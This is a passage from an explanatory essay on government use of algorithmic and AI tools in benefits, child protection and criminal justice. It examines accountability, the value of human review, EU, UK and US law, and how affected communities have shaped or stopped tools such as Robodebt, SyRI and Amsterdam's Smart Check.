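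Schmitz and Bryson describe an old bargain in which public officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions and in return carry little personal blame as long as they follow the rules. This works if somebody further up, ultimately an elected politician, answers for the rules. The finding on Morrison weakens the arrangement because it lets the politician rely on the officials too. It is sensible for either side to rely on the other, but when both do, an unlawful scheme can go ahead without anyone having to check it.

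Software worsens the problem of many hands by adding developers, vendors and data suppliers to the contributors. But it also makes the problem easier by recording the disputed decision in a form that investigators can read. Investigators didn't have to reconstruct what thousands of compliance officers were thinking to learn how Robodebt calculated a debt.

### The person nearest the machine

When many people contribute to a decision, nobody may be held responsible for it, or people may blame whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little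 control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. They made fatal mistakes, and much of the coverage blamed them. Elish argues that the designers had created a job in which people were likely to fail, because automation left them with little practice but they still had to take over at the hardest moments.

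Neither benefit scandal fits this pattern neatly. The inquiries mostly blamed ministers and senior managers, and few people blamed the clerks. Under Robodebt there was often no clerk to blame, and the nearest human was the recipient. When a person's averaged income did not match their declarations, the department presumed they had failed to report income and added a penalty. Elish wrote about operators, so applying the idea to recipients stretches it, but it describes them well. They paid for the software's error, and for three years this preserved the government's reputation for being tough on cheats.

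The idea applies more directly to officials who use AI at work. Social workers have told researchers that they take full responsibility for AI-written notes, but they did not design the software, choose its vendor or set how long it keeps the audio. Their councils' rules make them answerable for every sentence. That is fair if they have time to check the notes. If a manager has used the time saved to add cases, the same rule makes the social worker a crumple zone for the council's decision to adopt the tool.

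Officials who fear being blamed for a wrong decision have a reason to follow the tool, because they can then blame its recommendation, as in Albright's account of Kentucky's judges. The agency can respond that the official made the final decision.

### Does a human check help?

After scandals like these, lawmakers often demand that a person review what the software produces. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this is a mistake. Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

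Green argues that people are bad at the oversight these policies require. In most of the research Green reviews, they cannot reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and their overrides often make decisions worse. The policies also do harm by making flawed tools look safe without correcting them. Because a human has the last word, an agency can adopt software it could not otherwise defend, and it can blame the human if something goes wrong.

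The Dutch case supports Green. Officials reviewed every flagged file by hand, which satisfied any rule against purely automated decisions, but they did not know why the model had flagged each one. They could look for missing receipts but had no way to notice that the model was selecting people by nationality.

Robodebt is evidence to the contrary. The human check in the old process worked fairly well because the officer could ring an employer to find out when a person had worked. Once the department removed that step, false debts multiplied. In Allegheny, screeners were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong. Green's first step is therefore too strong as a general claim about officials, though it holds for the weaker bail judges.

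The cases differ in whether the official has information that the tool lacks and is free to act on it. A screener who hears a worrying call can see that a score of 2 doesn't fit. Someone looking only at the tool's output has nothing to compare it with. Even a good reviewer can correct only individual cases, and Robodebt's fault was a rule that applied to all of them. Colleen Taylor saw and reported that fault. An override button would have helped the recipients whose files reached Taylor, but the rest would still have received their letters.

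This objection is weaker against Green's second step. Human review can correct some errors and still serve as an excuse for adopting a bad tool, as when Allegheny's officials answered criticism of their thresholds by saying that staff can always override them.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify in writing why the decision is suitable for one at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the justification. This would delay adoption, and an agency that has to justify software but not its existing practices may keep those practices, including bad ones. For a scheme aimed at 866,857 cases, the delay would have been a minor drawback.

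Australia has adopted a narrower rule. The Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that any legal advice on this go to ministers with the proposal. The government told the anti-corruption commission in February 2026 that it had implemented these recommendations. A minister who now approves a scheme like Robodebt should receive the lawyers' warning with the proposal, and would find it much harder to plead ignorance afterwards. The rule depends on somebody asking a lawyer, and it does not cover a tool that is lawful but inaccurate, or one that an agency buys without a budget proposal.

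## What does the law require of those who adopt a tool?

Robodebt was unlawful under ordinary benefits law, and would have been even if a clerk had worked out the averages by hand. Laws written for automated decisions and AI add to this older law. They can ban some uses and give the affected person notice that an agency used a tool, reasons for the decision, review by a human, and a remedy.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these laws. It covers the companies that supply AI systems and the "deployers" that use them (for example, a benefits office that scores applicants with AI). The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which the Act mostly lists by purpose. These include AI that assesses who qualifies for public benefits or how likely someone is to offend, AI that helps officials examine asylum claims, and AI that helps judges interpret facts and law.

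The Act would not cover some tools that have done the most harm. Robodebt would probably not have counted as AI, because the Act's definition requires inference and Robodebt divided a total by 26. A child protection score like Allegheny's does not clearly match any entry on the list. The Act also exempts software that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, and agencies may argue that this exemption covers tools for drafting notes.

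### A deadline that moved

The Act's high-risk duties were originally to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes. The stated reason was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards by October 2026.

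If a system is on the market before December 2027, the Act applies only once somebody significantly changes its design, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The cutoff depends on when the supplier first sold that model, not when a particular customer bought it. An agency could therefore apparently buy a model in 2029 that was first sold before the cutoff and has not changed since, and still have until August 2030 to comply.

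Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. That complaint is fair from the viewpoint of a company that will face the same duties later, but for someone an agency scores in 2028, the delay may determine whether the duties apply.

### Notice

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, once the high-risk duties start, to tell people when a listed system makes, or helps an official make, a decision about them. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the person's right to an explanation. A separate EU directive governs notice from police and other criminal justice bodies. It lets them delay or withhold information that could obstruct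 an investigation, so people with the most at stake may be told the least.

The United States has no general law requiring officials to tell people when they use AI to make decisions about them. In 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to notify people adversely affected by AI, but its replacement memo of April 2025 dropped that instruction. Since January 2026, Texas has required state agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. This helps someone using a chatbot, but not someone who never sees the AI an official uses to score their file.

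Some states already regulate police reports written with AI. Since January 2026, California has required these reports to carry a disclosure and the officer's signed confirmation that they reviewed the contents. Police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, so a defence lawyer can compare the two. Utah requires a disclaimer and a similar certification. Neither law covers a caseworker's or probation officer's notes.

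### Reasons

The best-known American case about giving reasons for decisions is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Police linked Eric Loomis to a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

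Loomis could see the scores and the answers that went into them, and could have corrected a wrong answer. But the company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the court could see how the software weighted the answers or where it drew the line between medium and high risk. Loomis argued that nobody can test a score's accuracy without knowing how the software produced it.

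The court let the sentence stand, largely because Loomis could check the inputs and because the judge had given other reasons for it and said it would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court set limits for later cases. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report containing the score must also warn them that the formula is secret and that some studies have found that the tool rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

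Being able to check the inputs is weak protection, as some Robodebt recipients found after confirming a correct annual income. The other ground is just as hard for a defendant to overcome, because a judge can nearly always name a further reason for a sentence. The judges Esthappan interviewed admitted to citing the score when it suited them.

A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, gives defendants the calculations behind their own scores, and bars developers from claiming trade secrecy to block this access. If Wisconsin had applied such a rule to sentencing, Loomis would have had the formula, though not necessarily a different sentence.

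In Europe the right to an explanation comes from two laws. One is the AI Act, whose *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets people who believe a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify those systems start in December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the article yet.

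The other is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which already gives people subject to a fully automated decision "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that this means explaining in plain terms how the agency used the person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

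The CJEU dealt with a similar problem long before AI. In a speech, Biltgen (2024), a judge on that court, described how Spain had turned away two non-EU citizens, each married to an EU citizen, because of alerts in a shared European border database. Germany had entered both alerts without giving a reason. In 2006 the court ruled that Spain should first have checked whether either person posed a real threat. An official who acts on an unexplained risk score is in much the same position as those Spanish officers.

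### Human review

Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to the law firm TLT, an organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law allows it. Even then, the person can normally ask for a human to review the case and can contest the result.

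A government can use the last exception to authorise its own automated decisions. Dutch law permits fully automated decisions that are necessary for a public task and don't involve profiling, which is why speeding fines can lawfully be issued automatically from camera records.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid it by having an employee review each result. Data protection regulators said in 2017 guidelines that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this to Uber and found that staff had played little more than a symbolic part in some decisions to dismiss drivers. But the rule still depended on proving what the employee did, which is hard for someone outside the organisation.

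In December 2023 the CJEU made this easier in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after Germany's largest credit agency. A bank refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it would not reveal the weights. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, since the bank made the final decision. The bank's employees formally made that decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

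If both arguments had succeeded, nobody would have had to comply with Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as seeing a "risk of circumventing" the rule. The court held that producing the score is itself the automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes this condition as the score having a "determining role". The German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

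Later in December 2023, Austria's highest administrative court applied the ruling to a public agency. The country's employment service had built a model that sorted jobseekers into groups by their chance of finding work, and advisers made the final decision about each person's support. A lower court had accepted that the advisers' role kept the system outside Article 22. The highest court overturned that judgment and sent the case back, because the advisers' decisions might draw strongly on the model's result.

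The test sets no number for "strongly." In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. American tools are outside EU law, but they show how the test might work. ICE officers almost never overrode their tool's advice to detain, so it would very probably count as deciding. Virginia's judges followed the recommendation to divert only 44 percent of the time, so their tool probably would not. Allegheny's staff followed 61 percent of automatic screen-ins, and a court could rule either way.

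Oddly, the test also means that the more often officials reject a tool's advice, the less the law protects the people whose cases they decide by following it. To show that officials nearly always follow a score, an affected person needs to know how often they override it, and only the agency has that figure.

EU lawmakers are now revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The European Commission's original proposal would have made it easier for companies to automate decisions about contracts, but it would have changed less for public agencies, which mostly rely on laws that authorise such decisions.

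The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell the person, let them comment, provide a human review on request and allow them to contest the result. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

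The UK Act defines a solely automated decision more usefully, as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A caseworker who clicks "accept" forty times an hour should not count as meaningfully involved, but ministers can make regulations about what counts. A person who proves that the click was meaningless now has a right to ask for a review, whereas previously the decision might have been unlawful from the start.

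The AI Act regulates the people who do the reviewing. From December 2027, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Green's research raised the question of whether such people can catch a tool's errors. A weaker duty to train staff already applies, and the 2026 amendments weakened it further. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that.

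American rules on review are patchy. The 2025 OMB memo tells federal agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Since July 2025, Virginia has required that a human make every decision about bail, sentencing, probation and parole, and that defendants be able to challenge an AI tool's recommendation. Its judges were already making those decisions, so the law mainly protects against a future change.

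### Uses that the law stops

The AI Act has banned a few uses of AI outright since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The two bans that matter most here concern social scoring and crime prediction. Authorities may not use AI to score people on their social behaviour if this leads to unjustified or unrelated harm. They also may not use it to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

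The word "solely" also narrows the ban on crime prediction, which does not cover AI that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. A bail tool that counts earlier convictions would probably remain legal if a judge made the decision.

Courts can also stop a tool that is not on any list of banned tools, as a Dutch court did with SyRI. SyRI let public bodies combine records on work, tax, benefits, housing, debt and more, and ran them through a risk model that flagged people to investigate for fraud. The government did not tell people they had been flagged. It also refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt.

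On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation for SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting benefit fraud, breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But they held that such an intrusive law needs proportionate safeguards, and neither the people flagged nor the court could check how the model worked. The government had also used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, which created a risk that it would link poverty or a migrant background with fraud. The court declared the legislation non-binding, and the government did not appeal.

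The Wisconsin and Dutch courts faced nearly the same problem, a risk model that outsiders could not inspect, and reached opposite results. The secrecy counted against Loomis in Wisconsin, who could not show that the score was wrong, but in The Hague it counted against the state, which could not show that its intrusion was justified. The results differ partly because the challengers asked for different things. Loomis wanted a new sentence, so the court had to decide whether the score had changed the old one. The Dutch campaign groups attacked the law behind the tool and did not have to prove that it had wronged any particular person.

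### Does the law reach the decision to adopt?

Most of these rules take effect after an agency has chosen a tool. Fewer apply to the choice itself.

| Law | Before the agency uses the tool | In each case | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rights assessment; no unregistered systems; some uses banned | Notice, explanation, trained oversight | Bans apply; most other duties start December 2027 |
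| EU data protection law | Data protection assessment; legal authority for fully automated decisions | Human review, explanation, right to contest | In force |
| UK data protection law | Data protection assessment | Notice, human review, right to contest | Revised rules in force since February 2026 |
| US federal memo | Testing and impact assessment, unless waived | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
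| Connecticut | Impact assessment for discrimination | None specific to AI | In force since February 2024 |
| Wisconsin (*Loomis*) | None | Warning to the judge; independent reasons | In force |

The AI Act's main check on adoption is the fundamental rights impact assessment, set out in the European Commission's *Article 27*. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups this is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the body will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Private organisations that provide public services, such as social care or housing, must do the same, according to the European Commission's *Recital 96*. The 2026 amendments let agencies reuse parts of the data protection assessment they already have to write.

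The agency writes the assessment itself, so the people who want the tool are likely to be the ones who describe its risks. It sends the results to a regulator but needs nobody's permission to go ahead. Still, the duty would have forced somebody in the Dutch tax authority to write down which groups its risk model would affect. A stricter rule bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from an EU database, though the part of the database that covers police, immigration and border systems is closed to the public.

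The OMB memo has firmer wording. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems, assess their impact, train the staff who run them and set up monitoring, and they must stop using any that do not meet these requirements. But each agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, for instance where they would seriously impede critical operations. The memo may also not cover ICE's detention tool, because headquarters writes the tool's scoring rules by hand and the government's definition of AI probably excludes such software.

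Connecticut goes further on one point by requiring a state agency, before it starts using an AI system, to assess whether the system would discriminate unlawfully. The agency may not use the system if the agency's head concludes that it would. That judgment is made within the agency, whereas some American cities require their councils to approve surveillance technology, as a later section explains.

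Older law sometimes controls adoption better than laws written for AI. Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state gave that decision to an algorithm, and many people lost hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the system in 2017 because the state had not properly notified the public that its rule change included adopting the algorithm. The state could try again with proper notice. The notice requirement is modest, but it covers the decision to adopt the tool, and it applied whether or not the software counted as AI.

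### What is enforced

The EU's bans on certain AI uses carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far it can fine its own public bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in mid-2026, a year after the deadline, that several countries had not appointed the authorities that will supervise AI systems. Only a few, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had told the Commission whom to contact.

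People wronged by a high-risk tool may complain to these authorities, but the AI Act gives them no right to compensation. The GDPR does, and its regulators have been enforcing it since 2018, so for now it is the more useful law for people in Europe.

Federal agencies in the United States largely police themselves under the OMB memo, which gives individuals no right to sue. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the AI law, and only after giving an agency or company 60 days to fix the problem. Colorado passed the broadest state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed its start date.

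Governments that have had to give up a tool have usually done so because of pressure from lawsuits brought under general law. Human rights law ended SyRI, benefits law ended Robodebt, and rule-making procedure stopped the Arkansas system. Britain's Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and officers examined the red ones more closely. It dropped the tool in August 2020, after a migrants' rights charity and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged it in court but before any judge had ruled.

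Campaign groups or legal aid lawyers were behind all four challenges. They had the time and expertise to challenge the tool itself, which someone fighting one decision rarely has. Someone in Masterton's position who only wanted the debt gone would have had little reason to continue the case once Human Services cancelled the debt.

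## Can the people affected influence or refuse a tool?

Lawsuits ended SyRI and the Arkansas home-care algorithm only after the authorities had used both on people. An objection could prevent more harm if it came while an agency was still deciding whether to adopt a tool. The strongest protection at that stage would be a consent rule, under which an agency could use a tool only on people who had agreed to it.

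### The case against requiring consent

Defendants do not choose their judge, the sentencing law or the questions the judge asks. Parents cannot turn an investigator away just because they dislike the agency's methods. The law gives officials this power, and voters can replace lawmakers. On this view, a risk score is another method officials use, and anyone who dislikes it can vote, complain or sue.

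A right to refuse might not protect people for long either. If the defendants who expected low risk scores agreed to be scored and the rest refused, judges would soon treat a refusal as a high score.

The people affected by a decision also have different interests in it. A parent under suspicion may want the agency to know as little as possible, while the child may need it to know more. A person robbed by a released defendant had a stake in the bail decision, but nobody could have asked them beforehand. If parents or defendants could veto a tool, they would be deciding for these other people too.

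Consent makes more sense where a refusal has little effect on other people. Social work teams in the Dutch city of Amersfoort want an AI assistant to write up their conversations, and they would ask each resident's permission. A caseworker can still take notes for a resident who says no. Even so, the city's first question to its digital ethics panel was how to make residents trust the assistant enough to agree, according to the panel's advice, *Inzet AI-assistent voor gespreksverslaglegging wijkteams Amersfoort* (Klankbordgroep Digitale Ethiek, 2025).

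These are good arguments against letting each person veto a compulsory decision, but weaker ones against giving affected people a collective say over adoption, since the argument from elections holds only if elected officials make the decision. Detroit's police began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract that the city council had not approved. In 2023 Amsterdam's councillors learned of a model for screening welfare applicants in the month its trial was due to start. Some affected people can't vote, including children and most people ICE detains.

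### What affected people can add

When an agency wrongly flags a welfare applicant, it loses some staff time, while the applicant may wait weeks for money to live on. The applicant can't apply to another agency instead. People who suffer most from an error and have no way to leave have a stronger case for being heard than customers who can go elsewhere.

The people affected also know things that the records leave out. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) gave 39 Milwaukee residents, 14 technical experts and seven police officers an interactive heat map of crime reports. Users could change settings such as how far the effect of each crime spreads. The officers tended to accept the first map they saw. Residents and technical experts changed the settings and learned that the "hotspots" depended partly on those choices. Residents also compared the maps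 with what they knew of the city and questioned whether the tool's purpose served the public.

The study included only seven officers, too few to support broad conclusions about police in general, and they had little at stake in a laboratory exercise. But the study weakens the claim that ordinary people can't understand such software well enough to have a useful opinion.

### What families told researchers

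Two groups of researchers have asked American families about risk scores in child protection. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare services, agency employees and service providers. They found that people were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system that would use them, which a more accurate score would do little to change. Two of the five researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, helped to build Allegheny's tool, and the study looked for ways to make people more comfortable with algorithms.

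In slides for a 2020 talk, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, Chouldechova reported that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But telling a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child sounded to them like a threat, and they were wholly opposed to any mention of a statistical tool. An agency could take this as a reason not to use one, or to use one quietly, but quiet use would be the opposite of the greater transparency that Brown and colleagues recommend.

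Working independently of any agency, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* whether such tools should exist. They ran seven online workshops with 35 people, 14 of whom described themselves as parents affected by the system. Most of the others were caseworkers or other professionals. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how the tools work, followed by an hour's discussion and an exercise in which participants proposed changes.

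Of the 32 participants who answered a survey question about current tools, 19 disagreed that the tools would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed. Only one participant trusted child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and 26 did not. Parents expected more investigations, and expected to have to fight "this computer system", as one put it, as well as the agency. Caseworkers expected to be blamed if they disagreed with a score and a child then came to harm. A few participants, mostly agency staff, thought the tools might reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

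Some participants interpreted the data differently from the developers. Colorado's tool treats past contact with child protection as its best predictor of danger. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, said that six earlier cases meant the system had failed to help six times. Others wanted software that advises teachers and doctors when not to report a family, or that evaluates the child protection agency itself. Several would accept predictions used to offer help. Allegheny County was already planning something like this because the families who most need its services often don't use them, according to its *Draft Ethical Report* (2020). But some participants feared that accepting help would bring families to the attention of people who must report suspicions.

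The survey figures do not measure what affected families in general think. Stapleton and colleagues recruited through contacts in social work and an organisation that trains parent advocates, which probably drew in people with strong views. The study excluded anyone under 18, and only one or two participants were known to have grown up in foster care, so children, whose interests may conflict with their parents', were almost unrepresented.

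Better ways to challenge decisions might not persuade people to accept AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a German study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly, and they still rejected it.

### Meetings in Allegheny and a vote in Detroit

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined what happens to objections after an agency asks for views. They analysed 22 documents about three American cases: Allegheny's tool, facial recognition in Detroit and a surveillance law in Oakland, California. For each document they noted who speaks, what words describe the public's contribution, how officials justify the decision, where in the text the public appears, and which known objections are missing.

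In a 2019 list of questions and answers, Allegheny County described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the tool. Its evaluators named agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as participants. Advocacy groups may have spoken for parents, but no document records a family as a participant. People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already held.

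Families in Brown and colleagues' workshops had objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger. Pandey and Saxena found no trace of that objection in the county's documents. Dare and Gambrill, in their ethical analysis for the county, found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument. If accuracy is the test, an objection to scoring families at all cannot count against a tool.

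Detroit's residents had a public forum on 29 September 2020, when the city council heard testimony on the facial recognition contract and voted to extend it. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. Councilmember James Tate defended the vote on behalf of crime victims, arguing that they want every available tool.

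Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as a mere preference that other concerns could outweigh. But Tate may have understood Petty and disagreed. The city is majority-Black, so many of the victims Tate had in mind must have been Black too, and the conflict was partly between affected people.

Opponents won an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city uses new surveillance technology. It exempts "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council approves in closed session.

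### Oakland's ordinance

Oakland has the strongest arrangement of the three. Residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, and in 2016 the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of volunteers. A later ordinance requires the police and other departments to get the city council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. Before approving it, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected.

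Pandey and Saxena attribute the residents' power to four conditions. The law established a binding power to refuse before any dispute arose. The commission was independent of the departments it reviewed. The department had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful. Departments had to report every year.

The commission only makes recommendations, and the elected council makes the binding decision, but only after the department has explained itself. Leaving the decision to elected representatives answers much of the democratic objection to consent. The commission had nine unpaid members and no full-time staff. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice went to court, arguing that the police and the city attorney's office had not handed over documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena do not name any purchase that the ordinance stopped.

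### What the documents can prove

Pandey and Saxena argue that record-keeping itself is part of the reason officials ignore the public. An agency decides beforehand what it will record, such as attendance or comments on data security, and a demand not to use the tool fits none of its categories. They call this the "legibility trap".

The documents are good evidence of what Allegheny chose to write down, but they can't show why the county kept its tool. Officials may have known about the objection and rejected it, which would make the sparse record a result of the decision rather than a cause. To find out which it was, researchers would have to interview the people who decided, or compare agencies that kept different kinds of records.

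Some of the evidence is also thinner than the count of 22 suggests. Petty's words come from a radio station's report. The study was meant to include a document from the community in each case, but the eight listed for Allegheny all came from the county or people it commissioned. Disagreements over coding were resolved by discussion, and the paper gives no figure for how often the coders agreed. Its introduction attributes the "exigent circumstances" clause to Oakland's law, while its findings attribute it to Detroit's. Because the four conditions come from one city, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

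### Amsterdam asks its benefit recipients

Amsterdam went further than Allegheny by consulting benefit recipients directly. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to select which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been choosing them, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records or visit homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them, without bias against vulnerable groups.

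The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved it.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the experiment, but the city continued it. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and over three meetings the council got it to use fewer facts in the model and drop age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the model disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, although the model also looked for serious errors. Paul de Koning,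 who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members felt so strongly about the benefits system.

Amsterdam's first test of its welfare fraud algorithm, in May 2022, found bias against migrants. Figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that the size of the bias depends on how it is measured. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and had the city run tests on its data.

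| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing wrong | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The city chose the measure in the second row as its definition of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, because flags on them were more often mistakes. Choosing between these measures is a moral decision, and the people who would be investigated had as much reason to make it as the data scientists did.

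The developers then adjusted the weight of past cases in training until the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, but this widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. In a pilot in mid-2023, the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding real problems. The bias also reversed, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

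The model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. The threshold was too low because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could have raised it. The reversed bias has been harder to explain.

De Koning's team wanted about another year on the project, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. He later told councillors that a pilot with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised it. The city had spent roughly €535,000, the Pulitzer Center reports. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that her council had always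 called the old system discriminatory.

So the recipients changed what went into the model, but the test results and the prospect of political criticism ended it. The city's record partly supports Pandey and Saxena. The summary on Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable input" but omits its call to stop. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists better judgment than staff among its advantages.

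In December 2023 the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) did so. This may have had nothing to do with Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) reserves at least six of up to twelve seats on the council's successor for benefit clients or their representatives. But the executive appoints the members, and the rules bar anyone whose term on the old council has ended (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

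### How opponents stopped a tool in St. Paul

Opponents in St. Paul, Minnesota, stopped a data-sharing project without having a veto. In 2018 the city, the county and the school district agreed to pool data so that analysts could identify what predicts a young person's involvement with the justice system. The three partners had held a community event beforehand, but the Star Tribune's *St. Paul area leaders nix data-sharing agreement* (2019) reported that Anne Barry, a senior county health official, admitted it was hard to see any connection between what people said there and the agreement.

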